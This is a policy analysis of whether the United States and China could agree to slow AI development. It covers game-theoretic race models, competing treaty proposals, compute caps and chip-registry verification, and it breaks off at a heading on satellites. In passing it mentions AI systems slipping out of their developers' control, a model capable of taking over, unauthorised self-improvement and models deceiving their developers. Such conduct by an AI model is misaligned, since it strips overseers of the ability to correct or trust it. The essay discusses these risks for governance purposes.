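*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. People who favour a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over other great powers. But a system that could defeat any army could presumably also defeat that state's own, so losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give such an advantage only if its abilities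 grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control.

The two authors take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can accept their whole argument and still want to race. But the argument does show that anything that raises the value of winning also makes an accident worse.

#### What would follow from the three premises

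Even if all three premises are true, they rule out only an American slowdown that China doesn't join, not a joint one that each side can check. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent refused because China did, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind, though the Center concedes that it might not.

Trump's objection goes further because it would apply even if China agreed to slow down. He said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and a joint slowdown would require some openness. At the Shenzhen summit he again opposed any "globalist regulation" that would "control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". He promised joint guardrails the same week, which may mean that his view is shifting, but guardrails need not limit the speed of development.

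Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On this account, the United States expects to keep its lead, so neither country wants to freeze the race. McGuire still sees the dialogue as useful for building confidence and helping both governments understand the risks.

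Before the summit, the Center for American Progress proposed that the two countries set up an emergency line, define what counts as a genuine security threat, create a working group on pacing, commit to publishing research on controlling AI, and issue a joint statement on loss of control. The countries set up the line and a general dialogue, but the dialogue's stated aims do not include pacing.

### A model of the race

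*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to work out when a pause would serve each country's own interests. Most of its seven authors are at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. In the paper, superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people in almost all economically important work, whereas the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general.

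Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause here is temporary, so somebody still builds superintelligence in the end, but safely. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer. The authors based this figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome this bad. Four parameters determine the choice:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading state is ahead. At Δ = 0 the two are level.
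- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a state loses nothing by coming second, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. At C = 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed helps.

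A state that wins safely gets 1, one that loses safely gets 1 − W, and both get −C if the winner loses control. Let p be a state's chance of winning, s its own chance of staying in control if it wins, and r the same chance for its rival. Its expected payoff is

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

A state that pauses has s = 1, and a state that races has s = 0.85. Racing against a paused state multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

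#### A worked example

Suppose two states are equal (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, its odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, which gives it an 82% chance of winning.

If both governments think C = 1, a win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average to a lone racer, so its payoff is 0.82 × 0.70, or 0.57. The state that pauses wins 18% of the time, which is worth 0.18, but faces a 12% risk (0.82 × 0.15) that the racer loses control, so its payoff is 0.06. The table repeats the calculation for higher values of C, with everything else unchanged.

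| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races, one pauses | Racer 0.57, pauser 0.06 | Racer 0.33, pauser −0.19 | Racer −0.53, pauser −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 each | −0.03 each | −1.08 each |
| Stable outcomes | Both race | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |

An outcome is stable if neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. At C = 1, racing is better whatever the other state does. A state that races gets 0.57 instead of 0.50 if the other pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if the other races. So the only stable outcome is that both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say "China won't pause" are describing this situation.

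At C = 3, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.50 by pausing too and 0.33 by racing, so a mutual pause is now stable. A mutual race is also stable, because a state whose rival races still does better by racing. The outcome therefore depends on what each state expects the other to do. At C = 10, a state does better by pausing whatever its rival does, though only slightly better if the rival races. In this example, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 1.6, and a mutual race stops being stable at about 8.9.

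Between those values, whether a state should pause depends heavily on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. At C = 2 it should pause only if it puts that chance at 79% or more, while at C = 3 a chance of 48% is enough. A government that is more afraid of losing control therefore needs less confidence that the other side will pause.

#### The four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues call the three situations in the table Preemption, where both race; Trust, where both could pause or both could race; and Safe Harmony, where both pause. A fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the other races because that is its best chance of catching up.

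The general condition for a state to pause when its rival does is

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1,

where s is 0.85 and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the example, the threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. The two governments could therefore make a pause more attractive by lowering the stakes, for example with a credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence. When Trump says that the winner of AI wins, he gives Beijing a reason to assume that W is close to 1.

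Nobody knows the real values. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a paper by members of the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls it "a separate question" whether the conditions for a pause are met today. The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the creation of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain in 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since revoked the order, so it is a poor guide to what Trump or Xi believes now.

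The incidents of 2026 may have changed more minds. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the United States could influence China just by sharing honestly what it has observed and how it is responding. She considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control could look like. A detailed briefing for Chinese officials might raise their estimate of C, and wouldn't require either side to trust the other's intentions.

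#### What the model leaves out

In the model, each state chooses once, between full speed and a complete pause. Real governments can slow down partly, watch what the other does and change course. This could help them slow down together, because a state that sees its rival cheat can start racing again before it has lost much. It also means a pause that is stable this year may not be stable next year.

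Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes each state knows how far ahead or behind it is, both put the same value on C, and the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds. The model includes only two players, and they expect that more would make a pause harder. In practice, Chinese leaders may believe the United States will keep control of its AI models, or be certain that it won't, and either belief changes what they should do.

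The model also treats each country as a single actor. But Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have disagreed over whether to sell chips to China, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. A president with two years left in office may care less about a danger five years away.

The model also makes a pause look better than it should. It assumes that a pause would eliminate the risk of losing control, and it leaves out the money and military advantages that a state gains from AI along the way. Those gains increase what a state gives up by stopping. According to Roussel and colleagues, a rival analysis, RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, does count them.

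Besides racing or pausing, states can sabotage each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players with this option. In the simplest version of the game, which is played once, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. None of these models predicts what the two countries will do, but the KU Leuven model shows that racing is not always the rational choice.

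### Asking for restraint while widening the lead

The United States issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei's plan also combines an invitation to China with tighter chip controls.

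The race model shows why these aims conflict. Suppose C is still 3, at which two equal states could agree to pause, but one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice (Δ = 0.2). The weaker state then races, because its payoff is 0.12 if both pause but 0.15 if it races while the leader pauses. The leader's best response is still to pause (0.45 against 0.30), but it would have received 0.88 if both had paused. The weaker state now joins a pause only if C is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two states were equal.

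The example shows which way each further increase in the American lead shifts China's incentives, but it doesn't show that the lead is already too large, because nobody can convert a lead of seven months into a value of Δ.

Amodei defends a lead on the grounds that it gives the United States time to slow down without losing. In the model, the leader's threshold for pausing does fall as its lead grows, but an American lead also makes restraint harder for China. His is therefore a good argument for a short slowdown by the United States alone, though a lasting one needs China to join.

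Another reply is that chip controls give Beijing something to bargain for. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best option for doing so. But Washington can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to relax them. On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. China can also apply pressure, including through its controls on rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

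The Center for American Progress replies that cooperation requires shared self-interest, not trust. In the model, this holds if governments fear losing control enough. With these numbers, the weaker state's threshold never rises above about 4.2, so a government that puts C at 5 would join a mutual pause however far behind it was. But neither the American nor the Chinese government behaves as though it puts C that high.

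Bessent sees no conflict, at least on military AI, where he says the agreement has "nothing to do with competition". He is probably right about that and about incident alerts, since neither requires the leader or the follower to give up much. A limit on the pace of development is different because it affects who wins.

The nuclear precedent that Amodei cites also involved a narrower gap. The SALT talks opened in 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles, so a cap left the two sides about level, whereas a cap on the pace of AI development today would keep China behind. If both countries halved their pace to 7 index points a year, the American lead would stay at about 8 points, but China would need about 14 months to cover that distance instead of seven. Beijing would have good reason to reject such a rule unless the rule let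 China catch up or gave it something else in return.

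## What an agreement with Beijing would need to contain

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development would have to specify who must obey it, what it limits, how the limit changes over time and what China gets in return. Americans have proposed terms ranging from a hotline to a worldwide halt that could last decades. The Chinese government has published principles, but none sets a maximum rate of progress. The hardest clause to agree on may be the one that determines whether the United States keeps its lead.

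### From a hotline to a halt

The Center for American Progress makes the most modest of the four proposals, a list of five deliverables for the September talks. One of them, the emergency line, now exists as the incident channel. The definition of a "genuine security threat" would identify dangers serious enough to justify pacing. The think tank would start with a narrow definition and expand it later.

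The working group would include officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups from both countries. It would explore what CCTV meant by joint testing and possible regulation. Washington would consult its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism. Both countries would publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI, and the presidents' joint statement would commit both countries to discussing the pace of AI development.

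None of this limits AI development. The aim is to find out whether Beijing would negotiate a limit at all, without letting distillation and export controls take up the meeting. Reuters reported an earlier American idea that would have asked laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center considers that idea too weak for the danger.

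Amodei has suggested a series of steps. Before the September summit, he hoped that Trump and Xi would ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. In the longer term, he wants the two countries to "put a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", which he expects to be "very difficult" because of AI's military value. Both remarks appear in A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a blog post that ridicules them. The last step is a global pause, which he raised briefly in his September essay while calling an agreement "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In November he wrote that he still opposed a pause.

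Even Amodei's support for a speed limit is new. In January 2026 he thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026).

His first step would be a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both countries have joined, already forbids governments to develop them, so a new agreement would add something mainly by requiring AI companies to stop their models from helping anyone else do so. This fits Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and neither country would have to give up any of its position in the race.

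*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's international plan, combines pacing with a broader set of policies and has governments coordinate internationally before they regulate much at home. The project's August post on the US frontier suggests that the reverse order may be better, with American rules first and an international agreement as soon as possible afterwards. The project also considers its domestic rules promising for international use, with some changes: the temporary pause, the compute shares, the nine-month age limit on models used in AI research, and the cap on estimated risk.

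A minimum age for the AI models that researchers may use could backfire if only the United States adopted it. American researchers would have to use models at least nine months old, while Chinese researchers could use their country's newest models, which are about seven months behind the frontier. The Chinese researchers' AI assistants would therefore be roughly two months more advanced. Applying the limit in both countries would remove this problem.

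The group also suggests a way to adjust the risk cap without a treaty. The United States would start from the level of risk it could achieve by acting alone, respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and relax the cap if China sped up. This would let the two countries slow down gradually, as long as each could see what the other was doing.

The strongest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned for years about human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could carry out smaller ones freely.

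Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the upper limit on computation, and training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times the limit, so nobody could train a new model on either scale. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Owners could keep only small groups of chips outside monitored facilities, for example up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

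The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full halt.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who is bound | What China would gain |
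|---|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | Nothing yet | Both governments, by political promises only | American safety research and warnings of incidents |
| Amodei | AI-assisted biological weapons first, the rate of AI progress later | The United States and other democracies, and China if it agrees | A slower American frontier, but no relief from chip controls |
| AI Futures Project | Compute for capability research, the age of models used in AI research, or estimated risk | Frontier companies, first in the United States and then in both countries | A slower American frontier, probably with the gap intact |
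| MIRI | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Eventually every country | An equal seat on the council and an end to American advances |

### Chinese terms and joint scientific statements

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, presented in October 2023, calls for human control of AI and testing based on levels of risk. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. The reference to coercive measures is evidently about American export controls. The CCTV post added two conditions of its own, that security be separated from competition and that there be proof the rules bind American companies.

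Beijing is also likely to want a role in writing the rules. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as objecting that Amodei's plan would exclude China from global AI governance. The charge is partly fair, because Amodei's second step has democracies set standards and limits among themselves. If Washington presented those limits to Beijing as a finished text, Chinese officials would have an easy reason to refuse.

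Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more specific terms. The March 2024 Beijing statement, with its ban on unauthorised self-improvement, came from a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the next meeting, in Venice that September, participants called for national AI safety authorities to agree on registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. A tripwire is a test result or event that triggers a response both sides have agreed in advance.

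Several of the same people, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, argued in a May 2024 article in the journal Science that governments must be prepared to halt the development of models with worrying capabilities. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who has advised the Chinese government on AI, co-wrote the article.

These texts come closest to a shared checkpoint, but they set no limit on the pace of development below it, and the scientists don't speak for their governments. Still, a negotiator could use the texts as a first draft that neither side would have to treat as the other's proposal.

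### Which developers and which work

A treaty binds states, so each government would have to impose the limit on its own companies. Beijing could do so quickly, whereas Washington would probably need new legislation, because no existing American law caps training. Each government would also have to apply the limit to its own projects. Both European texts discussed earlier leave out military AI, and an agreement with the same exception would let a government move a banned training run from a company to its army.

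Amodei's doubts about a speed limit come from this problem. MIRI avoids it by limiting chips and training regardless of who owns the chips. It argues for acting soon partly because large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet. An army could presumably keep using existing models, since the ban applies to new training and research. That would make the agreement easier for generals to accept than a ban on military AI.

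Open-weight models cause a different problem, because developers in third countries can download a published model and improve it. Suppose a developer takes a model already trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trains it with another 10²¹. If the limit counts only the new training, the developer stays below even MIRI's lower threshold. If it counts the total, any improvement to that model is illegal, including safety training. An agreement could count the total but let developers apply for permission to do safety work.

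The agreement should also say whether a party may publish a model above the threshold if it trained the model before the agreement took effect. Beijing's draft rule from October, which would require licenses to export the weights of China's largest and strongest models, could help it control such releases. But a strict publication rule would hurt Chinese companies more than closed American developers, because Chinese companies rely on open weights to win users abroad.

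Permitted uses matter because a limit will be unpopular if people lose AI services they already have. MIRI would make explicit exceptions for safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project would have companies devote 70% of their compute to outside customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, most of them from the Institute for Progress, make a similar suggestion in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, they would have companies shift resources from the most dangerous research to safety or to spreading existing AI faster. They want this trigger before any slowdown partly because they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

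#### Sharing safety research

The Center for American Progress thinks that better methods of alignment and control give no country a lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret raises the chance that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. It suggests that the United States consider publishing some safety practices even if China does not. Chinese developers might then use them in open-weight models that Americans download.

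Safety research can also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, came partly out of alignment research and helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Under MIRI's rules, an official would have to decide whether a paper about controlling AI also makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project avoids that decision by requiring publication regardless of what the research achieves, but this would also give Chinese companies some American capability research.

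One compromise would be to share test methods, incident reports and evidence of models deceiving their developers, but not training techniques. This would leave out some valuable research, but each side could still show the other what worries it while giving away little that helps build a stronger model.

### A limit that keeps up with better methods

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective over time because algorithmic progress lets developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. The 1972 SALT agreement had a similar weakness, since it capped missile launchers but not warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted more missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads rose while the launcher limits held.

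If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at MIRI's upper limit would, after three years, achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. To keep capability constant, the council would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After about four years, the limit would reach 10²² FLOP, below which developers would initially need no permission. At the same rate, the allowance of 16 chips would shrink to one in about two and a half years.

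Scher and colleagues conclude that if such progress continued, no tolerable monitoring system could work for more than a few years, because ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A new approach might need far fewer chips than present methods. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

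Their argument is hard to refute for an agreement meant to last decades. A shorter agreement could tolerate some algorithmic progress, especially if the parties only wanted to slow AI development. The research ban would also be controversial, although MIRI thinks it would directly affect few people, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for this work.

That reasoning has weakened since November 2025, because AI agents can now do some of the work. MIRI's proposal focuses on training, but MIRI warns that once models can automate much of AI development, governments must also control how people run them. Amodei thinks this automation is already beginning, so an agreement drafted now would probably need something like the age limit on models used in AI research, alongside any cap on compute.

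#### Who revises the number

A cap could also be tied to measured capability, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its compute shares. Two countries would need a test that both accept, and there isn't one. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

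Amodei suggested in a CBS interview that embedded evaluators could also help set the limit by saying what pace they can keep up with, as 龙 recounts in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. The idea is appealing because pacing is meant to give oversight time to catch up. But a government could then raise the limit by hiring more evaluators, and no Chinese laboratory has embedded evaluators yet.

MIRI's proposal keeps its council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but if the council has two members, either can block a change. Better methods allow more progress under a fixed limit each year, so a government that wants faster progress would only have to refuse every revision. The agreement could instead cut the limit automatically unless both governments vote to keep it, so that a government that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the other.

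The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by qualified majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and the decision binds the countries that voted against it. Washington and Beijing are both unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI.

### Equal limits and the American lead

An agreement could be "equal" in several ways. MIRI's cap would set the same maximum for each training run in both countries. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times, so the United States could do more runs, but not larger ones.

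Limiting both countries to the same percentage of their compute would preserve the ratio between them. If the companies under the limit owned all the chips in both countries, and each could spend 5% of its compute on making models more capable, American companies would use 3.75% of the world's AI compute for this and Chinese companies 0.75%. To match the Chinese amount, American companies would have to spend 1% of their compute instead of 5%. A cap on the growth of capability would also preserve the gap, as the example of halving both countries' pace showed.

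Amodei wants the limit to preserve democracies' lead. In his September essay, quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that they should keep it "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation. Fist and colleagues also argue for extending the lead, to allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They want to avoid rules that systematically disadvantage cautious countries, and a cap that only the United States obeyed would do that.

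A country that is behind may accept a limit that preserves its rivals' lead if it gets something else it values, though perhaps only until it thinks it can do better outside the agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let Japan have three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan agreed partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

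For China, that something would most likely be chips. The four proposals treat export controls very differently:

- The Center for American Progress leaves them for other talks.
- Amodei would negotiate with China while "holding the line" on them.
- The AI Futures Project's domestic rules do not depend on relaxing them.
- MIRI would use them mainly against countries outside the agreement. As a founding member, China would presumably help to enforce the controls and no longer be their target.

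MIRI's approach seems the most likely to interest Beijing. A limit on training also makes chips somewhat less dangerous to sell, because the buyer can use them to serve customers but not to train a stronger model. China might still take the chips and then break its promise. Washington could reduce that risk by selling them in instalments, only for monitored data centres, and stopping deliveries after a violation. China would then benefit each year it stayed in the agreement, and the United States would not have to risk its whole advantage on one promise.

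### Other countries

The United States and China together have about 90% of AI computing capacity, so an agreement between them would initially cover most frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. If they instead slowed to half speed, a competitor two years behind would need about four years to catch up.

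A two-country agreement is therefore enough to begin with, but not for a halt that lasts decades. Some other countries would also need to join early because they control parts of the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan probably couldn't sign in the ordinary way. But it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and it might be able to join an AI agreement under a similar status.

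Gulf states have the money and energy to host very large data centres. A company could avoid the limit by moving its training there, unless the limit applied to the company based on where it is headquartered and to its chips wherever they were. The EU has about 5% of AI computing capacity, a third as much as China, and a law that already requires developers to report their largest models. It might join in exchange for a say in how the limit changes.

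The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to closed groups in general. It argues that an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten people inside and outside the coalition, and that a system that excludes much of the world would lack legitimacy and struggle to verify compliance. The Institute is criticising Amodei's plan, but the point about legitimacy also applies to a council of two. India or Brazil might ask why Washington and Beijing should decide what their companies may train.

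MIRI expects other countries to join once they understand the danger. Its proposed agreement would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that refused could face export controls and sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build a bomb. Most countries accepted, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even a few countries outside an AI agreement could undermine a halt if they had enough chips.

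### How long it lasts and how a country leaves

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI would keep its proposed halt in place until researchers had years of success solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for unemployment.

The disagreement is partly about whether AI can speed up safety research. If models could do ten years of human work in one, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think relying on AI for this research could work for a very cautious developer, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. The first models able to help might be misaligned, or too weak to solve the hard problems. Researchers would also get only one chance to find out whether their methods still worked on a system capable of taking over.

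Beijing and Washington could start with a two-year limit and renew it. An expiry date would reassure a government that feared being trapped in a bad deal, but companies might stockpile data and untested methods to use when the limit expired.

An exit clause depends on breakout time, which is the time a party would need to gain the forbidden capability after abandoning the agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in about a month. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. If an AI agreement had the same notice period, a departing country could finish three such runs before its withdrawal took effect, unless the limit and the monitoring stayed in force until the last day.

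If the parties dismantled their chips and chip factories, breakout would take much longer, perhaps a decade or more by MIRI's estimate. MIRI decided against this because people would also lose the AI services they use now. Under its proposal, other countries would therefore have only weeks or months to respond to a withdrawal.

### Whether arms control suits AI

Critics say an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control would fail because AI is too easy to hide. A Plebe's Site points out that countries could detect nuclear tests even with 1950s technology, whereas AI researchers can work on closed networks. The United States might discover a violation only when China used the resulting AI against it. Unlike missile launchers, AI chips also have peaceful uses and belong mostly to private companies.

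This criticism is stronger against Amodei's first step than against a cap on training. His first step is the most politically modest limit, but it is one of the hardest to check, because a small group could use an existing model to help design a pathogen with very little equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. A cap on training would be easier to check because frontier training still requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are harder to hide.

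Distrust between the two governments need not rule out a deal. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues, like the Center for American Progress, that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements in 1972 even though they did not trust each other.

The speed of AI progress is a more serious difficulty. The first SALT talks took two and a half years, and at 14 index points a year the AI frontier would rise by 35 points in that time. By comparison, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, released almost three years apart, differ by only 20 points. Negotiators could spend two years defining frontier AI and find that their definition described obsolete models.

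Two proposals deal with this in opposite orders. MIRI would start with small steps and leave the halt until last, as governments often did in arms control. That order requires little of either government early on, but may finish too late. The Korea Times would begin with a slowdown and use the time to build ways to detect secret projects, assess dangerous capabilities and handle incidents, but both governments would have to hold back before either could reliably check the other.

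A short freeze would limit that risk. If the United States stopped for three months while China secretly continued at 14 points a year, China would gain 3.5 points, less than half of a gap of about 8 points.

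## How compliance could be checked and enforced

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping an agreement to slow AI development. Inspectors can count chips and large data centres and measure their electricity use. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and research on better algorithms leaves little physical trace. A cap on large training runs would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on using AI in AI research. If one country cheated, the other would have few safe ways to make it stop.

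Existing rules offer little basis for checking compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and finds that all three rely on companies' self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking compliance with an international agreement. Most of the proposed measures apply to chips that inspectors already know about. Fewer are designed to find hidden chips, which is where Koopmanschap and Barten expect checking to fail first as limits become stricter. Much of this technical work comes from MIRI and the Existential Risk Observatory, where Koopmanschap and Barten work. Both organisations worry about catastrophic risks from AI, which gives them some reason to present strict limits as workable,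 though they also publish the weaknesses.

### How many chips a violation takes

The length of a training run is T = C / (n × r × u), where C is the training compute, n is the number of chips, r is each chip's peak speed and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, about the speed of an H100, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Sixteen of these chips need about five years at the same utilisation.

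The table lists these times alongside Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of how easily outsiders could find a site that nobody was trying to hide. The smallest site they consider has 100 chips.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Often not |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Rarely |
| 16 | 5 years | Harder still |

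About 80 chips, far fewer than a satellite can find, could break the limit within a year. Scher and colleagues therefore want countries to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same task. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years rather than five, because the calculation assumes 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

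Two lower thresholds would also apply. Developers could not use more than 10²³ additional FLOP to train a model that predates the agreement. For any run above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to review the code and data, then approve the run in writing.

A looser limit would need far fewer declarations. A violator would need about 8,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and about 80,000 to reach 10²⁷, the limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Satellites would find most sites of that size. A speed limit set near today's frontier is therefore easier to check than MIRI's halt, at least at first.

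Algorithmic progress erodes either kind of limit. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, in three years 16 chips could do in about 67 days what takes them five years now. Countries would then have to declare smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

Distributed training, in which separate sites train one model over ordinary internet connections, weakens the result further. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that a determined developer could exceed the draft's limit using only clusters below the size that must be declared. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the costs at large scale are uncertain. Rahman thinks that chip registries, limits on memory as well as speed, whistleblowers and inspections could together make such a project detectable again.

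### Registries and the supply chain

A registry would record the owner and location of each AI chip from the factory onwards. This looks feasible for new chips because production depends mainly on a few companies: ASML, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the three firms that make the fast memory that AI chips need. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Governments would give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips. A broken chip would stay in the registry until inspectors certified its destruction.

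The difficult part is inspecting China's own chip factories. The United States would want inspectors in the plants that make Huawei's chips, and China would have to give them access to an industry that American export controls are meant to hold back.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unidentified. That figure is an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of how many chips anyone is hiding. However, 1% of those chips would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

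Governments could start a registry now from sales records and compulsory declarations. The registry would show how much computing power each country has and where it is, so an enemy could use it as a list of targets in a war. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk in the START I treaty of 1991, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex.

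### Satellites and electricity

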